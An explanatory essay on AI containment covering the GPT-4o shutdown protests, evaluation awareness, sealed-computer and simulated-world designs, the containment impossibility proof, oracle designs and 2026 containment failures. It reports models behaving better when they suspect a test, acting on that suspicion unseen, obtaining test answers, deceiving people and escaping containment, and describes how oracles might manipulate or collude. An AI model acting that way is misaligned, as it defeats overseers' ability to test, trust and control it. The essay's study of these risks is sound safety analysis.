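In August 2025, OpenAI abruptly replaced GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model known for flattering its users, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and many described losing a trusted partner or companion, according to *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025). OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that over 21,000 people signed a petition to save it. One woman told the BBC that she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband. OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time, and some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o.

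Attachment was only part of the reason for the protests. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyzed 57,419 posts from the campaign. Among posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, the most common kind of reason, and 29% mentioned users' rights. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts and found that 27% showed signs of attachment and 13% showed signs of practical dependence, such as relying on the model for work.

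Switching a model off is one of the main ways to control it, and in August 2025 public pressure reversed a decision to switch off GPT-4o. People campaigned for the model because they liked its manner, though nothing suggests that it wanted to survive, planned to resist or asked for their help. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers this a safety problem, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

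The campaigners had influence because they were customers, even though they were not guards and had no authority over GPT-4o. A company that sold a confined AI's answers would also have customers who could pressure it. Choosing and training the guards carefully would not prevent this, because the pressure would be on the guards' employer.

Before OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o, it gave its newer models more personality and let users adjust how warm they were. These changes probably made users more willing to give up GPT-4o, but they may also make the newer models harder to switch off.

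## Could a virtual world or a sealed computer contain it?

Simulated worlds and sealed computers can make an AI safer to study, but neither can contain it completely while people are learning anything from it. Both work best with AIs that are not yet much smarter than people. Both depend on good engineering and careful staff, but a simulated world also depends on where the AI believes it is, and recent models are getting better at telling a test from real use.

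### Raising an AI in a simulated world

In 2010, Chalmers suggested putting new AIs in simulated worlds. An AI there cannot set out to persuade a guard if it does not know that guards exist. It also poses less physical danger than a robot, which from its first day would share our space and energy supply and could hurt someone. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* likewise argues that simulated tests can reduce risks to the outside world.

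Chalmers had listed some rules for such a world in a talk the year before. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about the talk, they included going slowly, allowing no external input and allowing no "red pills", which take people out of a simulated world in the film *The Matrix*.

Simulating a physical world in detail takes enormous computing power, which would itself limit how fast the AIs inside could think or improve themselves. A design that needs less computing power uses simple physics and runs the AIs' minds separately, as video games do. AIs in such a world would find no brain inside their heads, so they would struggle to redesign their minds. If the makers disliked what they saw, they could leave the AIs in isolation or slow down the simulation. Chalmers was reluctant to endorse switching it off, because that could amount to genocide if the AIs were conscious.

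### Information going out and information coming in

Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof simulated world is impossible, or at least pointless. If no information leaves the simulation, its makers cannot observe it or learn anything from it. Once they observe it, what they see can influence what they do, including whether they give the AI more access.

The danger depends on how closely people watch the simulation. In *The Singularity*, his reply to critics, Chalmers wrote that the greatest danger of leakage comes from observed simulations. He imagined superintelligent beings leaving millions of simulations to run unobserved and collecting only statistics at the end. Human developers could do this on a smaller scale, for example by recording only how often an AI attacked its simulated neighbors. An AI would find it hard to persuade anyone through a percentage. But developers could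 not tell from the percentage why the AI behaved well, which is what they most need to know.

Information coming in is a separate problem. An AI that knows nothing about people cannot tailor its behavior to them, so Chalmers wanted its makers to avoid talking to it or telling it about us. Even without a conversation, an AI that had read human writing could work out what its observers hoped to see and behave that way until they released it. Some information would get in anyway, because people would have designed the virtual world. If the world's physical constants were all round numbers in base ten, for example, an AI might suspect that its designers had ten fingers.

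Today's leading models don't meet this condition, because the human writing they are trained on covers psychology, computers, the companies that make AI, and proposals for confining and testing it. Putting such a model in a simulated medieval village would not remove this information from the model.

*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing information about specific training environments, tests and oversight methods from the training text of potentially dangerous models. Some models already seem to use this kind of knowledge. Cam cites a report that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 spontaneously considered how its actions during training might shape its later behavior. Cam believes the filtering is feasible but admits that the case for it rests heavily on intuition. Filtering would make particular tests harder for a model to recognize, but the model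 would still know that people exist and that they test AIs. Training an AI only on what happens inside a simulation would come closer to Chalmers's ideal, but the AI would lack the knowledge that makes today's models useful.

### What does good behavior in a simulation prove?

An AI's good behavior in a simulation is evidence that it will behave well outside only if it cannot tell the simulation from the real world, or would act the same way if it could.

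An example with illustrative numbers shows how quickly the evidence weakens. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new AI has dangerous aims. A safe AI would pass every test, while a dangerous one would fail 90% of the tests it mistakes for reality but pass every test it recognizes as a test.

| Share of tests that a dangerous AI recognizes | Chance the AI is dangerous after it passes one test | Chance after it passes 20 tests |
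|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 12% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 3.7% |
| 99% | 19.9% | 17% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

The last column assumes that each test has an independent chance of fooling the AI. If all 20 share a feature that gives them away as tests, passing all of them may prove little more than passing one.

An AI that is never sure whether it is in a simulation might behave well everywhere, in case it is being tested. But this doubt deters it less the more it could gain by misbehaving in reality, compared with what it would lose by getting caught in a test. If the gain and the loss are equal, the AI does better to behave whenever it thinks a test is more likely than not. If the gain is 99 times the loss, it has to be over 99% sure that it is in a test before behaving is the better choice.

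### How often do models recognize tests?

Models increasingly comment on being tested without anyone raising the subject. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn said the testing organization Apollo Research first saw this in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in about 1 or 2% of cases. The figure for a later model was 20.6%.

Models recognize tests more often when somebody asks them directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. For a random pair of one test and one real case, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three American companies' model families, the newest model did best. Because the models were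 asked to identify tests, these figures don't measure whether a model would think to look for one during a task.

Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of test awareness by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore.

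Developers do not have to teach models to recognize tests. OpenAI found that as it trained its o3 model and newer ones to be more capable, they reasoned more about whether they were being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers.

### Does recognizing a test change what a model does?

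Recognizing a test does not always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

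A small experiment found that a newer model cheated much less when told it was being tested, which is the pattern safety researchers fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. The line also hinted at what the test measured, so this result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's. It comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

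In 43% of the records from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how these choices changed. If the model behaved better because it suspected a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is, but the audit may make it look more dangerous if that suspicion led it to behave worse, as happened with OpenAI's agents.

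Reading a model's written reasoning would not settle this. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a Mythos model that acted on its awareness of a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Researchers have had some success altering the internal signals that represent being in a test, and Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed how models behaved. Altering these signals lets researchers check what a model does when it is less suspicious, if they have found all the relevant ones.

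Another option is to watch what the AI does in real use, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists alongside tests and adversarial audits. This avoids the risk that the AI will detect a simulation, but by then it already has some of the access that the simulation was supposed to delay.

### What if it takes real people for simulated ones?

The opposite mistake, taking the real world for a simulation, may be more dangerous, because the AI may think that nothing it does can hurt anyone. Mythos 5 may have made this mistake in July 2026, when it called the people it was deceiving "personas".

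Models often mistake real use for a test. In one part of their study, Li and colleagues showed six models only records of real coding work, and about half of the models' answers classed the records as tests. The models were answering a question about the records rather than acting on a belief.

Even a much more accurate AI would make this mistake often, because most of its conversations in wide use are real. Suppose one in 1,000 of its conversations is a test, and it recognizes 90% of the tests but mistakes 10% of the real conversations for tests. About 99% of the conversations it takes for tests would then be real.

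Raising an AI in a simulated world could make this worse. Everyone it had met would have been simulated, and it might have learned that hurting them had no lasting consequences. When its makers released it, they would be relying on it to notice that hurting people now did have lasting consequences, and to care about them.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks them to act the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, and says it is prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real". An AI that did this reliably would solve both problems, because its tests would be informative and it would treat real people well even when it mistook them for simulated ones. But this solution depends on the AI's own conduct, which the simulation was supposed to check.

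### What does a sealed computer have to get right?

Sealing an AI inside a computer does not require fooling it. Computer scientists have worked on a version of this containment problem since 1973, when Butler Lampson asked how to keep a program from passing data to anyone except the person who started it. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* explains Lampson's distinction between legitimate channels, such as a text screen, and covert channels, which are side effects of the computer's operation that nobody intended to carry messages. Designers can count and limit the legitimate channels, but they may not know about all the covert ones.

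In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) list what a container for a human-level or smarter AI would have to do. Their requirements cover much more than keeping it off the internet:

| Area | What the operators need |
|---|---|
| Software | Barriers that hold even if one layer has a flaw; records the AI cannot alter; automatic shutdown triggers it cannot remove; tests they can repeat exactly |
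| Hardware | No unintended signals; no leftover data from earlier tests; a way to return the machine to a clean state |
| Network | No internet access; no communication between separate tests |
| People | Rules about who may talk to the AI and how; no improvised connections; caution with everything it produces |

An air gap, meaning no connection to any other computer, deals with only part of this list. For example, an air-gapped AI could still alter the records of its own tests, so the operators might see what it wanted them to see. Air gaps also fail for ordinary human reasons, such as a developer adding a connection to get around a technical problem. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from very low to low after incidents in its cybersecurity tests, some of which were wrongly connected to the internet.

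The AI might test the barriers without being hostile. Babcock and colleagues imagine a very capable AI whose only goal is a high score in a Super Mario game. To that AI, bugs in the game and in the computer running it are both just part of its world, so it could end up outside its container while looking for points.

Babcock and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, with alarms in the outer ones, so that an AI that broke through an inner layer would set off an alarm before it got any further. In 2016, they wrote that no existing software met all their requirements, but that people could probably build a secure container from existing techniques and a few new parts.

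A major obstacle is that strict containment makes an AI much less useful and harder to study. An accessible off switch has almost no downside, but allowing an AI to answer only a few multiple-choice questions limits it severely. Babcock and colleagues thought that the AI research of 2016 needed only light measures, but that these would probably be too weak for an AI that could improve itself. It is hard to know when to switch to stronger measures, because developers learn how capable an AI is by testing it, and it might be dangerous to test before they have found that out. Starting with stronger measures would avoid this problem, but developers would often be restricting AIs unnecessarily.

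### Is containment mathematically impossible?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that the limits of computation rule out perfect containment. They start from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

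The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that can examine any program and its input. It always finishes, and it always reports correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any computation, T. It runs in isolation, so it harms nobody by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T and then does something harmful as soon as T finishes.
4. If T finishes, HaltHarm harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
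5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", T finishes. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
6. Because T could be any computation, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can contain it.

The proof is valid, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues use "containing" an AI to mean stopping it whenever it would harm people and letting it act whenever it would not. Doing both perfectly requires a procedure like Harm. A sealed computer that lets nothing out prevents the AI from acting on the outside world, so nobody has to predict which actions would be harmful.

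A checker could also be cautious, approving only programs it can prove safe and refusing all others, including some harmless ones. For example, suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and does harm only if it finds one. The program is harmless because the theorem is true, but nobody could have proved that before the 1990s. A cautious checker would have refused to run it, and the only loss would have been the use of a harmless program.

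The proof doesn't prevent people from settling particular cases either. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, notes that people can fully verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the puzzle of how long a program of a given size can run before it stops, which no procedure can solve for every size. When they wrote, the longest-running known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody knew whether another could run longer and still stop. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that none could.

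Operators can also limit how long an AI runs. They can check whether a computation finishes within a billion steps by running it for that many steps, even though no general procedure can determine whether a computation will ever finish.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that existing methods of proof work only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty would have to take in information about the whole world. This is a serious practical objection, since nobody can define "harms people" precisely enough to prove that today's models will never do it. Proving things about the container is easier because it is a simpler program than the AI. A proof that the container's software sends messages through only one channel would be valuable even if nobody could predict what the AI would say through that channel, but the proof would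 not cover hardware flaws.

The same kind of theorem applies to almost any question about what programs do, including whether a program will ever print a particular word. People use word processors despite this, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that we trust our phones without proof that they are safe. They doubt that such trust would be justified with a superintelligence, which might find a harmful possibility that nobody had checked.

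Yampolskiy argues that partial safety is not enough when human existence is at stake. That is a reason to hesitate before building a superintelligence, but a poor reason to leave one unconfined, because an unconfined superintelligence would not be proven safe either.

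## Can a confined AI be useful without being dangerous?

A confined AI can be useful and reasonably safe if people can check its answers without trusting it, or if they have approved every answer it could give. Mathematical proofs can meet the first condition, and choices from a short list can meet the second. Much of what people want from a smarter-than-human AI, such as new medicines and machines, meets neither condition. Several researchers have therefore tried to design an AI that would gain nothing by misusing its answers.

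### Safe but useless

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the dilemma in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If people buried an AI's computers in a dozen meters of concrete and never went near them, the AI could do no harm, but it couldn't cure cancer either. Its builders want it to change the world, and any channel that lets it do so also lets it do things they don't want.

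Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, who is supposed to bring new technology out of the box. She will almost certainly have to do things she doesn't fully understand, because the AI's task is to invent what people could not. In effect, the AI would be acting on the physical world through her.

Alice's job is to follow the AI's instructions, so unlike the guards in the AI-box game, she doesn't have to break any rule. Training her to resist manipulation would therefore do little good. She could try to check what she is building, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to inspecting a machine made by aliens with a strong incentive to trick her.

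They conclude that people might one day build an AI that wants good outcomes, but could not get good outcomes from a hostile one by confining it. They also expect commercial pressure to keep developers from trying.

### Does the argument apply to every kind of answer?

Every useful answer is a channel of influence, but some channels are too narrow or too easy to check to do much harm.

| What people ask for | What the AI can choose | What people can check before relying on it |
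|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | One of two replies | Whether they could accept the result of either reply |
| A proof that a computer can check | Whether to supply a valid proof | Every step, even if nobody understands it |
| A medical recommendation | A treatment | Its effects in a trial, except rare or delayed ones |
| The design of a new machine | A huge number of details | Whether it does its job, but not whether it does anything else |

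A confined AI's yes-or-no answer can still be dangerous if the question is whether to launch a missile. Its operators should ask a question only if they would accept the consequences of either answer, even if an enemy chose the answer. For example, if they ask which of two approved drugs to test first, the worst a hostile AI can do is waste a trial.

A medical recommendation is riskier, especially if the AI has designed a new drug. Suppose the drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including one such case, and a two-year trial cannot reveal a harm that takes ten years to appear. Drug companies face the same limits, but a hostile AI could deliberately design a drug whose harms a trial would be likely to miss.

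Alice's problem is most serious with a new machine. She can test whether it does what she wanted, but not for everything else it might do. If the AI designs an ordinary bridge, engineers can check the design by calculating the loads themselves. They have no such methods for a technology nobody has seen before, which is the kind of invention Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

### Proofs that nobody has to trust

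In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. He produced it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

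1. The statement of the hypothesis was correct. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
4. Several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted the proof.

None of these checks requires anyone to trust Claude or understand its reasoning. The proof file takes up 61.6 gigabytes, or about 500 billion bits, which is more than enough to hold a manipulative message. But people who rely only on the checkers' verdict need just one bit of information, which is whether the proof is valid. A hostile AI could still withhold a proof, but a sound checker would reject any supposed proof of a false theorem.

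People therefore have to trust the checkers. Lean's official checker once had a flaw, which developers fixed within four hours of its discovery, according to *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (新智元, 2026). Using several checkers makes it less likely that one flaw will let a false proof through. However, Claude wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, according to *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (虎嗅网, 2026). Operators who suspect an AI of being hostile should not rely on a checker it wrote, and should run the others on an isolated computer.

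Outsiders can also repeat the checks. In December 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample found by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof and ran it through three checkers, which all accepted it (Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026)).

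A computer check covers only the formal proof, but an AI may also supply an explanation in ordinary language. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to the written version. The formal proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A formal proof can be correct despite such a mismatch, but anyone who believes the written explanation because the formal proof passed the check is still trusting the AI.

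These proofs show what a confined AI could produce, although Claude was not confined when it worked on the Riemann hypothesis. According to a Quanta article summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. A hostile AI could have used that time to influence him. Other proofs may need much less contact, since most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

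Many mathematicians also want to know more than whether a proof is correct. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. To learn why the theorem is true, people would have to study what the AI wrote or ask it to explain. Either would restore the communication from the AI to people that the checkers had cut off.

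### How much valuable work can people check this way?

Nobody seems to have measured how much valuable work has answers that a computer can check this reliably. Such work needs a precise definition of a correct answer and a check that is much easier than finding the answer. Examples include splitting a huge number into its prime factors, which anyone can check by multiplying the factors, and finding a timetable with no clashes.

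Software partly qualifies because a proof can show that a program meets a written specification, but people still have to make sure that the specification describes what they want. An AI confined to this kind of work could still be very valuable. It might prove that important programs, including those used to confine AIs, are free of certain security flaws.

A proof checker probably can't verify most paid work, because no formal statement captures what makes a good teacher, a fair law or a well-run company. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) mentions constructing good arguments and proposing promising research as tasks that nobody knows how to score with a program. Experiments can test many other answers, such as a proposed medicine, but they are slower than a proof checker and can miss problems.

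### Choosing from a short list

Two designs aim to get useful answers from an oracle even when a computer can't check those answers immediately. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one message it could send would lead to its release.

One design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people have judged safe. A choice among 16 answers conveys 4 bits (2⁴ = 16), as much as four yes-or-no answers.

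A four-bit answer can be very useful. Suppose exactly one of 16 candidate drugs works. Researchers testing them in random order would need 8.5 trials on average to find it, so a correct answer would save them an average of 7.5 trials. A hostile answer would waste one trial, provided that all 16 drugs were safe enough to test. However, the oracle can't propose a drug that isn't on the list.

The operators reward the oracle according to how good its choice turns out to be. If it has to pick which of 16 companies' shares will do best, it might get a reward of 1 for picking the best performer, 14/15 for the second best, and so on down to 0 for the worst.

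Some choices are harder to score. If people fund only the research project that the oracle recommends, they can't tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does than the random one. People could judge the results themselves, but the oracle might then favor projects that impress the judges.

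The oracle can also make its own prediction come true, because people act on its choice. If it names a company, investors may buy the shares and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer does not change when the oracle's answer is announced.

Short answers that are each safe can also add up to a dangerous message. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many rounds might build such a message, so it must maximize only its reward for the current question.

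Several oracles could do the same thing together. Suppose people consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't score the first half until they have the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain if it led to their release. Scoring the first oracle's answer and shutting it down before starting the second would avoid this.

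### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give longer answers. The operators shut it down after each answer, before anyone reads what it wrote. Usually they then read the answer, and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally, at random, they hide the answer from everyone. An automatic system later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

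Suppose there is a 1% chance that nobody will read the answer. An honest forecast would earn an average accuracy score of 0.9, and a manipulative one would earn 0.2.

| | Chance | Reward for honesty | Reward for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read the answer | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody reads the answer | 1% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward | | 0.009 | 0.002 |

Manipulation can work only if somebody reads the answer, and in that case the oracle gets no reward whatever happens. It therefore does best by answering as if nobody will read what it writes. Reducing the chance that the answer goes unread to 0.1% would shrink the expected rewards for honesty and manipulation equally, so honesty would still have the higher expected reward. But the oracle must not be able to tell whether its answer will be read. If it knew that people would read an answer, it would have no reason to make that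 answer accurate.

The scoring rule also has to reward honest estimates. A penalty equal to the square of the error does this. If a share is equally likely to end up at $10 or $20, an answer of $15 will be off by $5 either way, for a penalty of 25. An answer of $10 will get a penalty of 0 or 100, which averages 50.

This arrangement makes learning slow because the oracle gets feedback only on unread answers. If 1% of answers go unread, it would need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores.

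The oracle also predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's errors fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones. Such errors are less of a problem for warnings, because if an oracle predicts an epidemic that would happen without its warning, people can act to prevent it.

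Questions that nobody can score automatically are a bigger limitation. To score the AI's answer about whether a medical treatment will work, people would have to test the treatment even when they had not seen the answer, and then enter the result into the scoring system. A question about whether a law is fair may never have a result to enter.

When an answer stays hidden, the operators must also resist asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects this, it will predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, so its forecast again depends on what an oracle tells people. As with the short list, the oracle's goal must also be limited to the current question. Otherwise it could use the answers people read to gain control over its future rewards.

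Both designs assume that the oracle wants the reward its designers chose, but training may not produce such an oracle. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that an AI can learn a goal that matches its designers' wishes during training and diverges from them later. An oracle that had come to value its own survival might ignore the 1% of cases that carry a reward and use the other 99% to influence its readers. A short list would still limit what such an oracle could do with a single answer.

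### An AI that cares only about what happens in the room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed an agent that could have a full conversation with a person and still gain nothing from influencing the outside world. The person, called the operator, sits with the computer in a sealed room. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and the AI gets no reward for any remaining steps.

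The AI tries to maximize only the reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards are fixed, so taking over the world would earn it nothing. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) explains that the AI has to learn this, and that it might learn something else instead. For example, it might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would later change that number.

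To prevent this, the design gives less initial weight to models of the world that need more memory during an episode. If each extra unit of memory halves a model's weight, one that needs 20 extra units starts with about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have. This favors models that treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- **The truth is among the options.** The AI starts with a set of possible models that includes a correct one. Cohen and colleagues make the set so large that nobody could run the AI in practice.
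- **Dangerous models need more memory.** Any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events can change the current episode's reward must need more memory than the true one. In the 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues offer only indirect evidence, which is that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments.
- **The physical setup works.** The room lets no information out while the door is closed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

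Under these assumptions, with a severe enough memory penalty, the AI will almost certainly stop using the dangerous models eventually. The proof doesn't show when this will happen, or what the AI might do before then. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to plan anything dangerous there. This is plausible for an AI that starts out knowing nothing, but much less so for one trained on human writing.

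The AI still has a reason to manipulate the operator inside the room, because he decides its reward. If he asks for a solution to a problem, it will do best by giving him the most convincing one, whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people could find the mistakes and improve how they judge answers. They suggest using the next episode to ask the AI for the best argument against its proposal. They add that if the AI threatened to cause harm outside unless the operator rewarded it, he could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he left.

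I think they underestimate the danger of convincing mistakes. The operator may come away believing in a design that kills people when somebody builds it. The AI would not have wanted those deaths, but it would have had no reason to prevent them. Alice would no longer be carrying out a hostile plan, but, like the operator, she still couldn't tell a good design from a bad one.

### An AI that predicts without wanting anything

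Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an AI with no goals. He leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit working to develop what it calls Scientist AI. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed a system that would explain and predict events instead of acting on them. It could help human scientists, check whether other AIs' proposed actions were dangerous, and assist research on building smarter AIs safely.

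*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and means of acting. Confinement limits the means of acting. LawZero wants to limit the goals as well, while making the system as intelligent as possible.

The central part is a predictor that takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", to which the predictor might answer 0.05. Two features of its training are meant to keep it honest:

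- **It treats most human writing as evidence of what people said.** If a web page claims that a drug works, the training data records that somebody made the claim. The predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This should teach it to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating them.
- **Its training never rewards the effects of its predictions.** LawZero compares the problem to a Brazilian soccer player who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game. Scientist AI's training uses a fixed set of data, so a prediction can't earn a better score by changing the world.

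A separate program decides whether to release each answer. Suppose someone asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor might put the chance at 55%. If it then estimated a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause serious harm, the program would withhold it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the AI inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. The paper contrasts this with earlier work on oracles, which looked for ways to contain a superintelligence once it existed.

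They also prove an upper limit on the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. For example, if the share is one in a billion and training increases it by a factor of at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

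Bengio and colleagues argue that the first number is tiny because causing a disaster would take many false answers that fit together, which random errors would hardly ever produce. They expect the second to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. The paper also sets out requirements for sorting the training data but doesn't give a complete method for doing it.

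In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero says the result is "not an absolute guarantee". It covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not honest mistakes, people who misuse accurate predictions, or agents that use the predictor to choose their actions.

Critics doubt that a powerful predictor would stay free of goals. One argues in a LessWrong discussion, *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, that the predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something like lasting goals could arise wherever its picture of the world was wrong. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor could model itself without preferring any outcome, and that a hidden goal would have to show up in either its stated reasoning or a pattern of inaccurate answers. They admit that it might hold some beliefs it could not put into words.

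Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, because leading AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. He says the biggest practical objection until recently was that people want agents. Bengio now believes he can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

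A harder test of the idea would be an agent that uses the predictor to compare a million plans and choose the one most likely to succeed. Even if the predictor had no goals and made only rare, unintentional mistakes, this search would tend to pick plans whose dangers the predictor had underestimated. If the chosen plan required Alice to build something she didn't understand, she would be relying on the predictor to have detected the danger.

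## Do developers confine their models, and has it worked?

Developers confine their most capable models during much of training and testing, then sell agents with access to the internet and customers' accounts. The confinement has failed repeatedly. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached systems that should have been closed to them, and in the worst cases nobody noticed for months. The known damage has been limited so far.

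### How much access do agents get?

Armstrong, Chalmers and Yudkowsky wrote about an AI whose keepers start with a closed box and decide what to let out. Companies now start by giving the AI access and then limit what it can do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, called dots, that each have their own computer and work across the apps the customer connects. Customers can set rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool, has a mode in which the agent works on its own while a filter blocks actions that look dangerous.

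Some limits on shopping agents come from the businesses they visit. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent and plans to block Google's and OpenAI's, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

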